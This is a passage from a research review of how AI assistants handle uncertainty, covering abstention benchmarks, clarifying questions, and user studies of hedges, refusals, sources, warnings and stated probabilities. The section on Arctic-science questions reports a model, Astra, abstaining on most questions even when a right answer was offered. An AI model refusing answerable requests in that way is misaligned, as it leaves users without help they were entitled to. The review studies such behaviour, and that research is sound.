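The problem is worse on hard medical questions. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), several questions share one pool of possible answers, and some of the right answers are missing from it. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the fewest errors of eleven models, but it still assigned an answer to 54% of the unanswerable questions in MedXpertQA-MM, a medical set, compared with 17% in QuALITY, a reading test. The Qwen models answered 90% to 100% of the unanswerable questions on every set. A model that doesn't know the right diagnosis can't easily notice that it is missing from the pool, so some of the errors on the medical set reflect a lack of medical knowledge.

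*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) applied the same idea to Arctic science with eight recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Astra.

| Models | Abstentions when the right answer was present |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% |
| Gemini models | 6.0% to 6.4% |
| Claude models | 36.1% to 48.5% |
| Astra | 63.0% |

Removing the right answer raised these abstention rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 points, and the increase was statistically significant for just two of the eight models. Whether a model abstained therefore depended mostly on its general tendency to abstain, and little on whether a right answer was available. Astra abstained on most questions even when one of the options was right, though some of those abstentions may have been justified because it didn't know which one. If the test had left out these paired questions and included only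 those without a right answer, Astra would have looked like the most reliable model.

### Training, or what users want?

Su and Cardie argue, without testing it, that assistants ask too few clarifying questions because training rewards answers human raters find helpful. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model with a saved version from each stage of training. In most scenarios, abstention improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then fell in the last stage, when reinforcement learning rewarded answers that software could verify as correct. If a preference for direct answers were the main cause, abstention should have fallen during preference training. These results better fit the earlier argument about scoring, that a model learns to guess when only right answers earn a reward.

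Questions with missing background were an exception, with abstention dropping sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few such questions. Tülu 3 is one family of models, and abstention here includes hedges and caveats, so these results don't show how preference training affects clarifying questions in particular.

The opposing view is that users often want a direct answer, so an assistant is not at fault for rarely asking questions. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for both sides in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*. They studied grounding, which is how people in a conversation establish that they understand each other. They used GPT-4o mini to label turns from WildChat and Bing Chat, two collections of real conversations with OpenAI models, and from MultiWOZ, in which people played the assistant.

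The language models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, and their users did so in 6%. Shaikh and colleagues present this as a threefold gap between models and humans, but it also compares assistants with users. People who played the assistant in MultiWOZ asked in only 2% of their turns too. The tasks differed, so the matching rates may be a coincidence, but a low rate alone doesn't show that a model asks too little. The earlier *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) compared models with people in the same role and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tried to establish understanding less often than the people did.

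Other parts of the logs suggest that direct answers often missed what users meant. Users reworded requests and corrected misunderstandings more often with language models than with human assistants. In WildChat, 12% of first follow-up messages reworded a request or corrected a misunderstanding. After such a message, the next one had a 30% chance of doing the same. Among users with several conversations, 10.7% of sessions restarted a session from the previous half hour. The logs can't show how many of these problems a clarifying question would have prevented.

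Shaikh and colleagues also built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a model to predict what the user would do next and used its predictions to decide whether the assistant should ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or simply answer. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. These models responded as expected to 96% of the messages that needed only an answer, but to 2% of those that called for clarification or a follow-up question.

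The second figure probably exaggerates the failure, because some of the expected questions look unnecessary. RIFTS labels "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing a clarifying question, although a list of common causes would be a reasonable first reply. It gives the same label to a request to predict a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion. The result depends mainly on chance, so an assistant should look up the teams' form and give probabilities. The predictions behind these labels were also weak, with an AUROC of 61%. In the logs, 45% of assistant turns gave more than the user had asked for, and some of that extra material may have covered other interpretations of the request, which a count of questions would miss.

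A preference for direct answers can therefore justify not asking many of the missing questions, especially where the user can correct a wrong guess with one more message, but it doesn't justify leaving out the assumption behind an answer. Beginning a reply with "For the 1967 film, ..." adds only a few words and still answers the user immediately, yet the models in Sadi and colleagues' test seldom did this. Unstated assumptions are the easiest mismatch to fix for developers who don't want their assistants to ask more questions.

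## What users do after being asked a clarifying question

Many experiments have used a language model to simulate the user. A simulated user nearly always replies and often has exactly the information the assistant needs. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, for example, it supplies the details that the researchers had removed from the task. Real people may overlook a question, answer it wrongly or give up. They also have to judge the assistant's final answer, and *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that they may check it less carefully after good questions.

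### Whether people reply

*An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) reports an online experiment in which a shopping system asked people questions to find a particular product. On average, they were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions. Most continued until they reached the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Between 66% and 84% found the system helpful. The participants had agreed to join a study, so ordinary shoppers might give up sooner.

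Between 12% and 17% of the replies contradicted the product's description. Wrong replies make asking less useful. In the earlier example with two readings, if 15% of replies led the assistant to the wrong reading, the score for asking would fall from 0.70 to 0.27, while the score for answering both would stay at 0.75. People probably make fewer mistakes about which film they mean than about a product's details.

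Where a question appears also affects whether people reply. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes several versions of a health chatbot. All ten participants replied to a version that asked questions for four turns before giving any answer. A later version gave long answers immediately, with questions in the middle or at the end, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. The final version put the questions in their own column, and people answered them much more often than an ordinary chatbot's. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that people using a search engine can skip a question and go straight to the results, so response rates from one interface may not apply to another.

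### Good and poor questions in web search

Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, had 89 people search the web and bookmark relevant pages. In one task, participants gathered information about the city of Bellevue, Washington. Some saw only search results, while others also saw questions above the results, with possible replies to click. A good question asked which Bellevue they meant and listed the city among the options. A poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. Participants clicked a reply to 63% of the good questions and 26% of the poor ones.

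| Questions shown during the search | Relevant pages found | Time | Relevant pages per minute | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 67 s | 1.7 | 3.33 |
| Poor only | 2.17 | 69 s | 1.9 | 3.00 |
| Middling only | 1.58 | 56 s | 1.7 | 3.63 |
| Good only | 2.96 | 90 s | 2.0 | 3.65 |
| Good ones mixed with others | 2.47 | 109 s | 1.4 | 3.32 |

Searches with only good questions had the best results, but they took longer than searches without questions. When the system showed a question at every step, whatever its quality, people found relevant pages more slowly. This evidence is weak because none of the differences from the first row is statistically significant. Poor questions lowered satisfaction, but people who saw only poor questions still found slightly more relevant pages than people who saw no questions.

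*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), a large study, found that good questions improved both search performance and satisfaction, while poor and middling ones did harm. It may therefore be better to show no question than a mediocre one.

Clarification can also give users a better experience without improving the system's performance, as in a voice search study cited in *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024). In Bing's search logs, dissatisfaction was 16.6% lower in sessions where people used a clarifying question than across the search engine as a whole, according to *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020). The paper warns that this comparison is not fully representative, and people who choose to answer a question may differ from those who ignore it.

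### Task outcomes in health, writing and programming

The largest experiment with real users, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 13,917 people to discuss medical symptoms with one of five versions of a chatbot in the Fitbit app. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user, two with standard medical questions and two with questions the model chose. Each version listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the list included the diagnosis the person had received from a healthcare provider.

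All four versions that interviewed users were more accurate than the version led by the user, by 27.57% on average. Accuracy was 77.5% with standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, which is not a significant difference. One of the four gave a provisional list at every turn, so an assistant can ask questions without making the user wait for a first answer.

This is strong evidence that questions can improve an assistant's answer when the user has the missing information. But only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and the accuracy figures don't show whether the answers helped people choose suitable care. Breda and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation in which a model's diagnostic accuracy was 94.5% when it read full case descriptions and 34.5% when ordinary people had to supply the details. Tests with a simulated user that recites a complete case would miss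 most of this drop in accuracy.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* measured what people thought of being asked clarifying questions. In its main comparison, 130 people discussed their own health questions with an ordinary chatbot and with one that asked for context. They were more satisfied with the second and found it more helpful and better suited to their situation. However, they had no clear preference for which to use in future, and rated the two about equally for helping them achieve their goal. Conversations with the second chatbot were also longer, at 4.5 turns compared with 3.7. The study did not measure whether people got more accurate information.

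Zheng and colleagues cite a 2025 writing study by Tix, which also measured preference. People favored documents that a model wrote after asking follow-up questions.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) comes closer to measuring what users understand. Fourteen programmers each completed one task with Claude Code and one with Aporia, a tool that asks yes-or-no questions about how a feature should work, such as whether a conference website should hide reviewers' names from authors. Both tools used the same model. With Aporia, the programmers made about three times as many design decisions, and their reported workload did not differ significantly.

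Afterward, participants described from memory the rules that their code enforced. The code contradicted 4.7% of the rules they described after using Aporia and 12.1% after using Claude Code. Aporia also kept a list of their decisions and wrote tests for each one, so the questions may not have caused all the difference. The questions didn't always make participants think, and one admitted to just clicking "yes" on some of them.

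*Curiosity by Design* (2025) describes another coding assistant that asks questions. In its user study, the researchers simulated the replies and ten students only rated the finished conversations, so the study can't show how programmers respond to the questions.

### Less checking after good questions

Zheng and colleagues studied what people do with the answer itself. Their 180 participants each handled three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as choosing a smart lock, renting an apartment or arranging a group dinner. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a preference that the request left open. For example, participants needed the lock installed within a week, but they could choose whether to install it themselves or hire an installer.

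Half of the participants received a recommendation immediately. The others first answered two questions about their preferences, each covering one part of the decision, and the recommendation followed their choices. One of the three recommendations met every requirement, and each of the other two broke one. A faulty recommendation for the lock matched the participant's wish to install it themselves but included a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot the fault by comparing the recommendation with the requirements displayed beside it. They then either accepted the recommendation unchanged or selected the parts they wanted changed and wrote a request for the changes.

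| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct ones | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty ones | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing | 81 s | 55 s |
| Asked for a change based on preference | 19% | 11% |
| Named the fault in a faulty recommendation | 38% | 30% (not significant) |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
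| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

In the statistical model, which reduces the influence of very long times, review time after questions was 0.77 times as long as without them. People who were asked questions also spent less time reviewing correct recommendations, so the difference doesn't depend on how they dealt with faults. Both groups opened the sources about equally often.

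General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior, and traces this distinction to earlier research on how people use machines. A trust questionnaire alone would have missed the change in reliance. Even so, 81% of the people who had answered questions agreed that the questions made them trust the final recommendation more, though they had no version without questions to compare it with.

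The extra acceptance of faulty recommendations was concentrated in the parts that the questions had covered.

| Location of the fault | Accepted unchanged | Named the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Any part, no questions asked | 39% | 38% |
| A part that neither question covered | 43% | 37% |
| A part that a question covered | 60% | 23% |

Participants who had answered questions were about as good as the other group at finding faults in the part that the questions didn't cover. In the other two parts, they saw a paragraph that matched a choice they had just made, such as how to install the lock. They were less likely to check the deadline, even though it was separate from that choice.

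### Why people checked less

Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. Answering questions may make people feel that the assistant has understood them and that the matter is settled, or the recommendation may suit them better and therefore look more carefully considered. The experiment can't separate the two. Without questions, the software picked a preference at random for each part, but after questions it followed the participant's choice in two parts out of three. People who were asked questions therefore had less reason to want a different option, so some of their extra acceptance was justified.

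Better fit doesn't directly explain most of the difference in acceptance between faults in covered and uncovered parts. When the fault was in a covered part, 9% of participants asked for a change based on preference, compared with 13% when it was in an uncovered part. That four-point gap is much smaller than the 17-point gap in acceptance. But people may also read a paragraph faster when it matches their choice. A third group could help separate the explanations if its members wrote the same preferences into their original request and received equally well-suited recommendations without being asked any questions. People may also have read faster because the questions had already introduced them to the options.

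The researchers prepared the recommendations in advance, and for each part they chose the best-rated of three candidate questions. Participants rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10, so the results may not apply to irrelevant or badly worded questions. The decisions also had no consequences for the participants, who might have checked a real apartment lease more carefully.

All the faults planted in the main experiment broke a requirement shown on the screen. Factual errors are probably harder to catch. In a pilot study with 21 people, six identified the broken requirement and only one identified a recommendation that contradicted its source. The main experiment left out factual errors for this reason, so it doesn't show whether clarifying questions make people less likely to notice them.

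### Better answers and better decisions

Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct recommendations and 13 for faulty ones. The questions made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether correct or faulty, but hardly changed how well they could tell the two apart.

Whether that helps depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If 10 of 100 recommendations are faulty, these figures imply that people would accept 13.5 more correct recommendations and 1.3 more faulty ones. The change would be worthwhile unless accepting a faulty recommendation is more than about ten times as harmful as sending back a correct one. In the experiment, where two thirds were faulty, people would accept 5 more correct recommendations per hundred and almost 9 more faulty ones. This assumes people check equally carefully at either error rate, but they may check even less carefully if the assistant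 is usually right.

None of these experiments measured whether clarifying questions improved people's final decisions. Breda and colleagues scored a list of diagnoses, Zou and colleagues counted relevant pages, and Zheng and colleagues' participants never received the changes they had requested. There is good evidence that asking improves answers when the user has information the assistant needs, and relevant questions also tend to raise satisfaction. Better answers probably lead to better decisions when the assistant is usually right, but this is an inference. If the assistant often breaks requirements, asking about preferences could make decisions worse.

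### Designs that might keep users checking

An assistant can reduce the risk by checking its answer before showing it. Zheng and colleagues suggest extra checks on the parts it asked the user about, because people are least likely to find faults there. For the smart lock, software could compare the bracket's delivery date with the installation deadline.

They also suggest showing what the assistant has verified and what it has only assumed. A label such as "installation: covered" could make matters worse, because users may think nothing is left to check. A clearer version would be "You chose to install it yourself. Deadline: 7 days. Bracket arrives: in 14 days." The user can then see the conflict without searching through the recommendation. A general hedge might make users more cautious, but it wouldn't show them what to check.

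Programmers' behavior with Aporia suggests that a list of decisions should be short. They returned to the tool's list and rated it 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, but most did not always look at the longer tests the tool wrote.

A stronger measure is cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think before they accept advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that it may reduce overreliance but require more effort. For example, after giving a recommendation, the assistant could ask the user to compare the delivery date with the deadline. This second question is worth the effort before a major commitment such as signing a lease, but hardly for a small purchase such as a cable.

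Zheng and colleagues did not test any of these designs. A developer could repeat their experiment with a list of requirements beside each recommendation and measure how many correct and faulty recommendations people accept. Both figures matter because a design that only makes people more suspicious would also lower the number of faulty recommendations they accept.

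## What users do with refusals, hedges and probabilities

When an assistant abstains, hedges or states a probability, the user has to decide whether to guess, look elsewhere or accept the answer anyway. Experiments on these responses measure reliance, trust and decision accuracy (whether the user's final choice is right). One of these can change without the others, as happened with clarifying questions, which raised reliance without significantly changing general trust.

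### Advice after an abstention

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether an assistant that sometimes abstains changes how people use its later advice. They recruited 600 people online and analyzed the 455 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Each participant made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Every decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice, but they never learned whether their choices were right.

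The control group received advice on all eight decisions. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when it judged that its input would help. On two decisions midway through the task, this group saw only "No advice available." On the last two decisions, both groups received advice that always recommended switching to a good option the participant had not chosen.

The results depended on how participants rated their own financial skill. The table compares the 115 who rated themselves highest (about the top 30% once ties are settled) with the other 340.

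| Measure | High self-rated skill: always advised | High self-rated skill: some abstentions | Others: always advised | Others: some abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted later advice | 38.2% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between the two groups of participants, although the drop among the less confident was not significant on its own. Weighted by group size, the two effects almost exactly cancel out, so a product test that reported only the average would show no effect.

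Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in confident participants' acceptance of advice. On decisions they initially got wrong, these participants accepted advice at similar rates before the first abstention, at 60.6% in the group with abstentions and 56.7% in the group that always received advice. Afterward, the rates were 67.2% and 41.4%, respectively. In an exploratory analysis, abstention also improved final accuracy more for confident participants than for the others. Participants' actual accuracy, unlike their confidence, did not predict how they responded to abstention.

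Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to lower mental burden, since people who trust their own judgment have to reconcile it with each piece of advice. However, they estimate this pathway at only 2.3 percentage points, while the gap in acceptance was 15 points, so most of the effect remains unexplained. They also measured burden after participants had made all their decisions, so it could partly reflect how the task had gone. Higher trust is an unlikely cause, because abstention did not significantly change these participants' confidence in the AI's recommendations.

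The software abstained at random, and all the advice in the experiment was good, so every abstention withheld useful advice. A real assistant would abstain mainly when its advice was likely to be wrong, and the experiment excluded that benefit on purpose.

### Satisfaction with an abstention

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied what people think of abstentions compared with right and wrong answers. They call these abstentions refusals, but the stated reason was always a lack of knowledge. Their 599 participants each rated 18 responses to general questions about subjects such as health, law and geography. One group saw no abstentions, two groups saw two, and two groups saw four. In one group of each pair, the assistant gave a reason for abstaining, which was that it either couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information.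 Half of the remaining answers in every group were false.

Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then with false ones, and least with abstentions. They noticed a difference in quality, rating false answers 0.82 points less accurate than true ones on a five-point scale. But the gap in satisfaction between answers and abstentions was 1.94 points, more than twice the 0.75-point gap between true and false answers.

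Giving a reason for an abstention raised satisfaction with it only when abstentions were rare. Satisfaction rose from 1.23 to 1.91 in the groups that saw two abstentions, but the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 in the groups that saw four was not significant. Even with two explained abstentions, average satisfaction over all 18 responses was slightly lower than with none (3.21 versus 3.38).

These ratings probably make abstention look worse than it would in use. Participants rated their satisfaction with "the AI's answer", and an abstention doesn't contain one. They also had no decision to make, so a false answer did them no harm. The experiment didn't measure reliance or decision accuracy.

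Ratings of the assistant as a whole were much less affected. The average score across 13 items, covering warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and willingness to use it again, did not differ significantly between the five groups. However, people with a strong need for definite answers rated the assistant that never abstained 0.41 points higher than the others.

Nahar and colleagues found that abstentions did not make the assistant's other answers more credible to users. They had thought abstentions might do so by signaling that the assistant answered only when it was sure, and they conclude that users don't automatically see caution as good judgment. But in their experiment, half of the assistant's answers were false whether or not it abstained on other questions, so participants had no reason to give those answers more credit. A fair test would use an assistant whose abstentions replace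 mostly wrong answers.

Refusals on policy grounds are different because the user may believe that the assistant could answer but won't. Nahar and colleagues cite three studies of such refusals. In one, brief denials frustrated people more than informative ones. In another, users rated refusals on ethical grounds lower than ordinary responses, and in the third they consistently preferred an assistant that complied. These studies don't show how people respond when an assistant admits that it doesn't know.

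### Hedges and the answers behind them

Nahar and colleagues build on an early experiment on hedging, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), in which about 400 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When it hedged in the first person, as in the title, participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. Their answers were also more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

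*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025) for the finding that a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust. More trust is an improvement only if the answers deserve it.

Rathi and colleagues tested whether hedges work the same way in different languages. They recruited 45 people for each of three language pairs (English with French, German or Japanese). Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in each language of the pair, along with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

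The researchers also had models answer multiple-choice exam questions and express their certainty in words. To estimate how often a person would accept a wrong answer when the model sounds certain, they multiplied the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong by the share of strongly worded replies that people relied on. The figures below are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Language | People relied on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Estimated risk |
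|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of certainty were weak ones such as "I think". But the same bilingual people relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English, probably because hedging is a normal part of polite Japanese and so is a weaker sign of doubt. A developer who translates a hedge word for word may therefore lose most of its effect.

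The risk figures are rough estimates because they combine two different sets of questions and assume that people rely equally often on right and wrong answers. Participants saw only how a reply began, so the experiment measured reliance on wording alone and did not measure decision accuracy. Leaving out the hedge is no safer, because people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones, according to earlier research that Rathi and colleagues cite.

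An answer can also include an explanation or links to sources, which give users something to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Their 308 participants each answered eight hard yes-or-no questions after seeing a fictional assistant's replies. Half of the replies were wrong. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the results, show the share of decisions that would be right if the assistant were right 50% or 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment.

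| Reply contained | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Right decisions, assistant 50% right | Right decisions, assistant 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with the assistant whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though participants clicked a link in only 22% to 28% of the replies that had one. If the assistant is usually right, explanations lead to more right decisions than sources do, because most of the answers they persuade people to accept are correct.

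Participants agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one reply included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained such a contradiction, and the researchers did not vary this deliberately, so the evidence is weaker. It suggests that when an assistant can't resolve a conflict, it should leave signs of that conflict visible.

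### Showing where the doubt lies

A hedge at the start of a 30-sentence answer doesn't show which sentences may be wrong. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that marks specific claims, ranks them by priority, explains how each might be wrong and suggests how to check it. They compared it with an interface that labeled the estimated support for sentences as low, medium or high. Eighteen people used both interfaces, checking five claims in a long AI-written text with each.

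| Measure | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 min | 22.3 min |
| Checks spent on claims without errors | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments about the checked claims | 62.5% | 72.5% (not significant) |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 3.9 |

U-Lens mainly improved how people spent their effort. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real ten-point gain in accuracy. The interfaces also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show whether the ranking, the narrower marking or the explanations helped most.

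Participants still used their own judgment, choosing the recommended way of checking in 43 of 90 cases. But some paid little attention to anything that U-Lens had not marked, and one said he would never check an error in an unmarked sentence. In *Is That Clear?*, people also checked some parts of a recommendation less carefully, but those were the parts that questions had covered. An interface like U-Lens needs to find most of the errors, because users may treat an unmarked claim as verified.

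### General warnings

Many products show the same notice under every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared this notice with more detailed warnings in an experiment with 500 US adults. Of these, 116 saw only the notice, while the other 384 first read a set of cards, each describing one risk of language models with an example from a health conversation. Some sets covered general risks and others covered risks specific to health. Half of the sets also explained how the technology causes these risks. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations between a user and a chatbot.

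| Measure (1 to 5) | Notice only | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use it | 3.97 | 3.85 (not significant) |

The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones did. Explaining the causes had no clear additional effect. After reading the cards, people were less inclined to prefer AI over a web search for medical questions and help managing a condition, but not for companionship. Many wrote that they would be more careful, though few said what they would check or how.

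Among people who saw only the notice, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards reduced both differences. Confidence rose only among people who already knew more, as measured by a two-question quiz, and fell among those who least enjoy analytical thinking.

Zhou and colleagues had hoped that the cards would raise confidence, but lower confidence can be an improvement for someone who was wrongly certain. The experiment doesn't show whether it was an improvement here, because the researchers did not observe any decisions to use AI or assess whether such decisions were sensible. Lower trust doesn't prove better judgment, since reading a list of failures would probably lower trust in almost any product. A general warning can make people more cautious overall, but it is the same for every answer, so users still need signs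 of uncertainty in individual answers to know which ones to doubt.

### People given numbers

Experiments on how people use probabilities began well before AI assistants. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had participants play the manager of a road maintenance company. Each simulated night, they chose whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze, which has the same structure as the earlier choice between paying for protection and risking getting wet. Some saw only a forecast of the lowest temperature, while others also saw the probability of freezing.

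The participants who saw probabilities made better decisions overall, salting more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it wasn't. They also trusted the forecast more. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, people given a single temperature became reluctant to act on them, and this effect was smaller among those given probabilities. People who have seen a probability are prepared for nights when the less likely outcome happens, while people given a single figure see the forecast as mistaken.

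*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on trust in published figures such as unemployment statistics. They had 5,780 participants in total, and one took place on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty when a report mentioned it, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly. Verbal statements of uncertainty caused most of that drop, while a numerical range had little effect. This result applies to missing knowledge, whereas Joslyn and LeClerc's is about forecasts.

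Both experiments used figures from a competent source. Language models' probabilities are often less accurate, and false precision could do harm. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested this by showing people an AI's stated confidence and having them bet on whether its answers were correct. Even a few answers with misleading confidence damaged trust and performance, and recovery was slow. Nahar and colleagues cite another study in which showing an AI's confidence in each prediction helped people adjust how much they trusted it. Numbers therefore seem to help if they are well calibrated, but the evidence on decisions about chance events comes from weather forecasts, not from AI assistants.

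Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody can give a figure for how often questions to a general-purpose chatbot lead to harm, whereas health communicators can report how many patients out of 1,000 suffer a side effect because they can count the outcomes. A number is therefore more practical for the chance of rain tomorrow than for a warning about the assistant as a whole.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

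Developers who avoid hedges and abstentions may worry that these will make users lose trust in the product. The experiments provide some evidence that they reduce trust in individual responses, but much less that they reduce trust in the assistant as a whole.

| Response | Effect on the rating of that response or figure | Effect on views of the assistant or source |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Much lower satisfaction than for any answer | No significant change in the overall rating |
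| First-person hedge | Less agreement with the answer | Less confidence in the system |
| Verbal uncertainty about a statistic | Slightly less trust | Slightly less trust |
| Numerical range for a statistic | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Probability of freezing | More trust in the forecast | Not tested separately |

The overall rating in the abstention experiment mixes trust with other attitudes, so it could hide a small loss of trust. But Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people judged a system that withheld uncertain predictions to be as competent and trustworthy as one that always gave them. The risk cards clearly reduced trust, but they described failures of AI in general rather than an assistant's doubt about one answer.

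Some loss of trust is also desirable. In the 2024 experiment, hedges made people trust the system less and make better decisions. A developer who measured only trust would have removed the hedges and made users' decisions worse.

A more serious problem is that participants in the abstention experiments rated false answers, or decided whether to follow advice, without finding out what was correct. The assistant could therefore lose trust by admitting ignorance but not by being wrong. Outside the laboratory, a user who acts on an invented answer often discovers the mistake, and the betting experiment suggests that confident errors then reduce trust for a long time. A fair test would compare trust after an honest "I don't know" with trust after a wrong answer that the user has found out about. The sessions also lasted less than half an hour on average, too short to show how repeated experiences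 of either kind affect trust.

Satisfaction ratings for single responses still matter because developers use them to train models. If people prefer a false answer to an abstention, training on their preferences will reward guessing. Nahar and colleagues give this as a reason to measure satisfaction and accuracy separately. To discourage guessing, a developer could show raters the correct answer before they choose between two responses.

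### The missing test of matching

No published experiment appears to test whether people make better decisions when the response fits the source of uncertainty. Wolczynski and colleagues assigned abstentions at random, and Nahar and colleagues assigned them to questions the models could answer. The experiments on hedges, sources and probabilities each varied one kind of response. None compared an assistant that matches its responses to the source of uncertainty with one that mismatches them or treats every request alike. The case for matching therefore rests on the calculations and model tests described earlier and on user studies of the separate responses.

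In the missing experiment, researchers would give all participants the same mix of ambiguous requests, missing facts and chance events, and pay them a small amount for good decisions. They would randomly assign each participant to one of three assistants.

| Request | Matched | Shuffled | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer on Gimme Shelter | Asks whether the user means the recording or the tour | "60% Merry Clayton, 40% Lisa Fischer" | "I'm not sure, but I think it's Merry Clayton" |
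| Composer of "Glad to Be Unhappy" | Looks it up and names Richard Rodgers | Asks which version of the song the user means | "I'm not sure, but I think it's Randy Newman" |
| Rain tomorrow | "30% rain, 70% dry" | Searches again, then says "dry" | "I'm not sure, but I think it will be dry" |

The important comparison is with the shuffled assistant, which asks, searches and states probabilities exactly as often as the matched one, so a difference between them can't come from the number of questions or the amount of doubt expressed. Comparing the matched assistant with the uniform one shows whether matching improves on the general hedge that a developer could add with almost no effort.

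Matching might help only because it supplies better information, such as the composer's name. To find out whether knowing the source of the uncertainty also helps, researchers could give two further groups the same answer with the same confidence, "I'm 50% sure". Only one group would also see the reason, for example that the request has two readings or that the assistant couldn't find a record. Participants would then choose whether to reword the request, search for themselves or decide at once. This would test Kirchhof and colleagues' proposal that an assistant should explain why it is unsure.

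The researchers should record how much participants earn, how often they accept right and wrong answers, how long they take to decide and how much they trust the assistant. Half of the participants should learn the correct outcome after each decision, so that errors can affect their trust. If matching raised the share of good decisions from 70% to 75%, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 1,250 decisions in each group. At 12 decisions per person, that is just over 100 people per group. The study would perhaps need twice as many, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

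A first version of the study could use responses that researchers have matched by hand, to show how much matching can help at best. A second version should have a real assistant identify the source of its uncertainty for each request, because models often misjudge it. An assistant that often asks clarifying questions about clear requests might serve users worse than one that always gives its best answer with a hedge.
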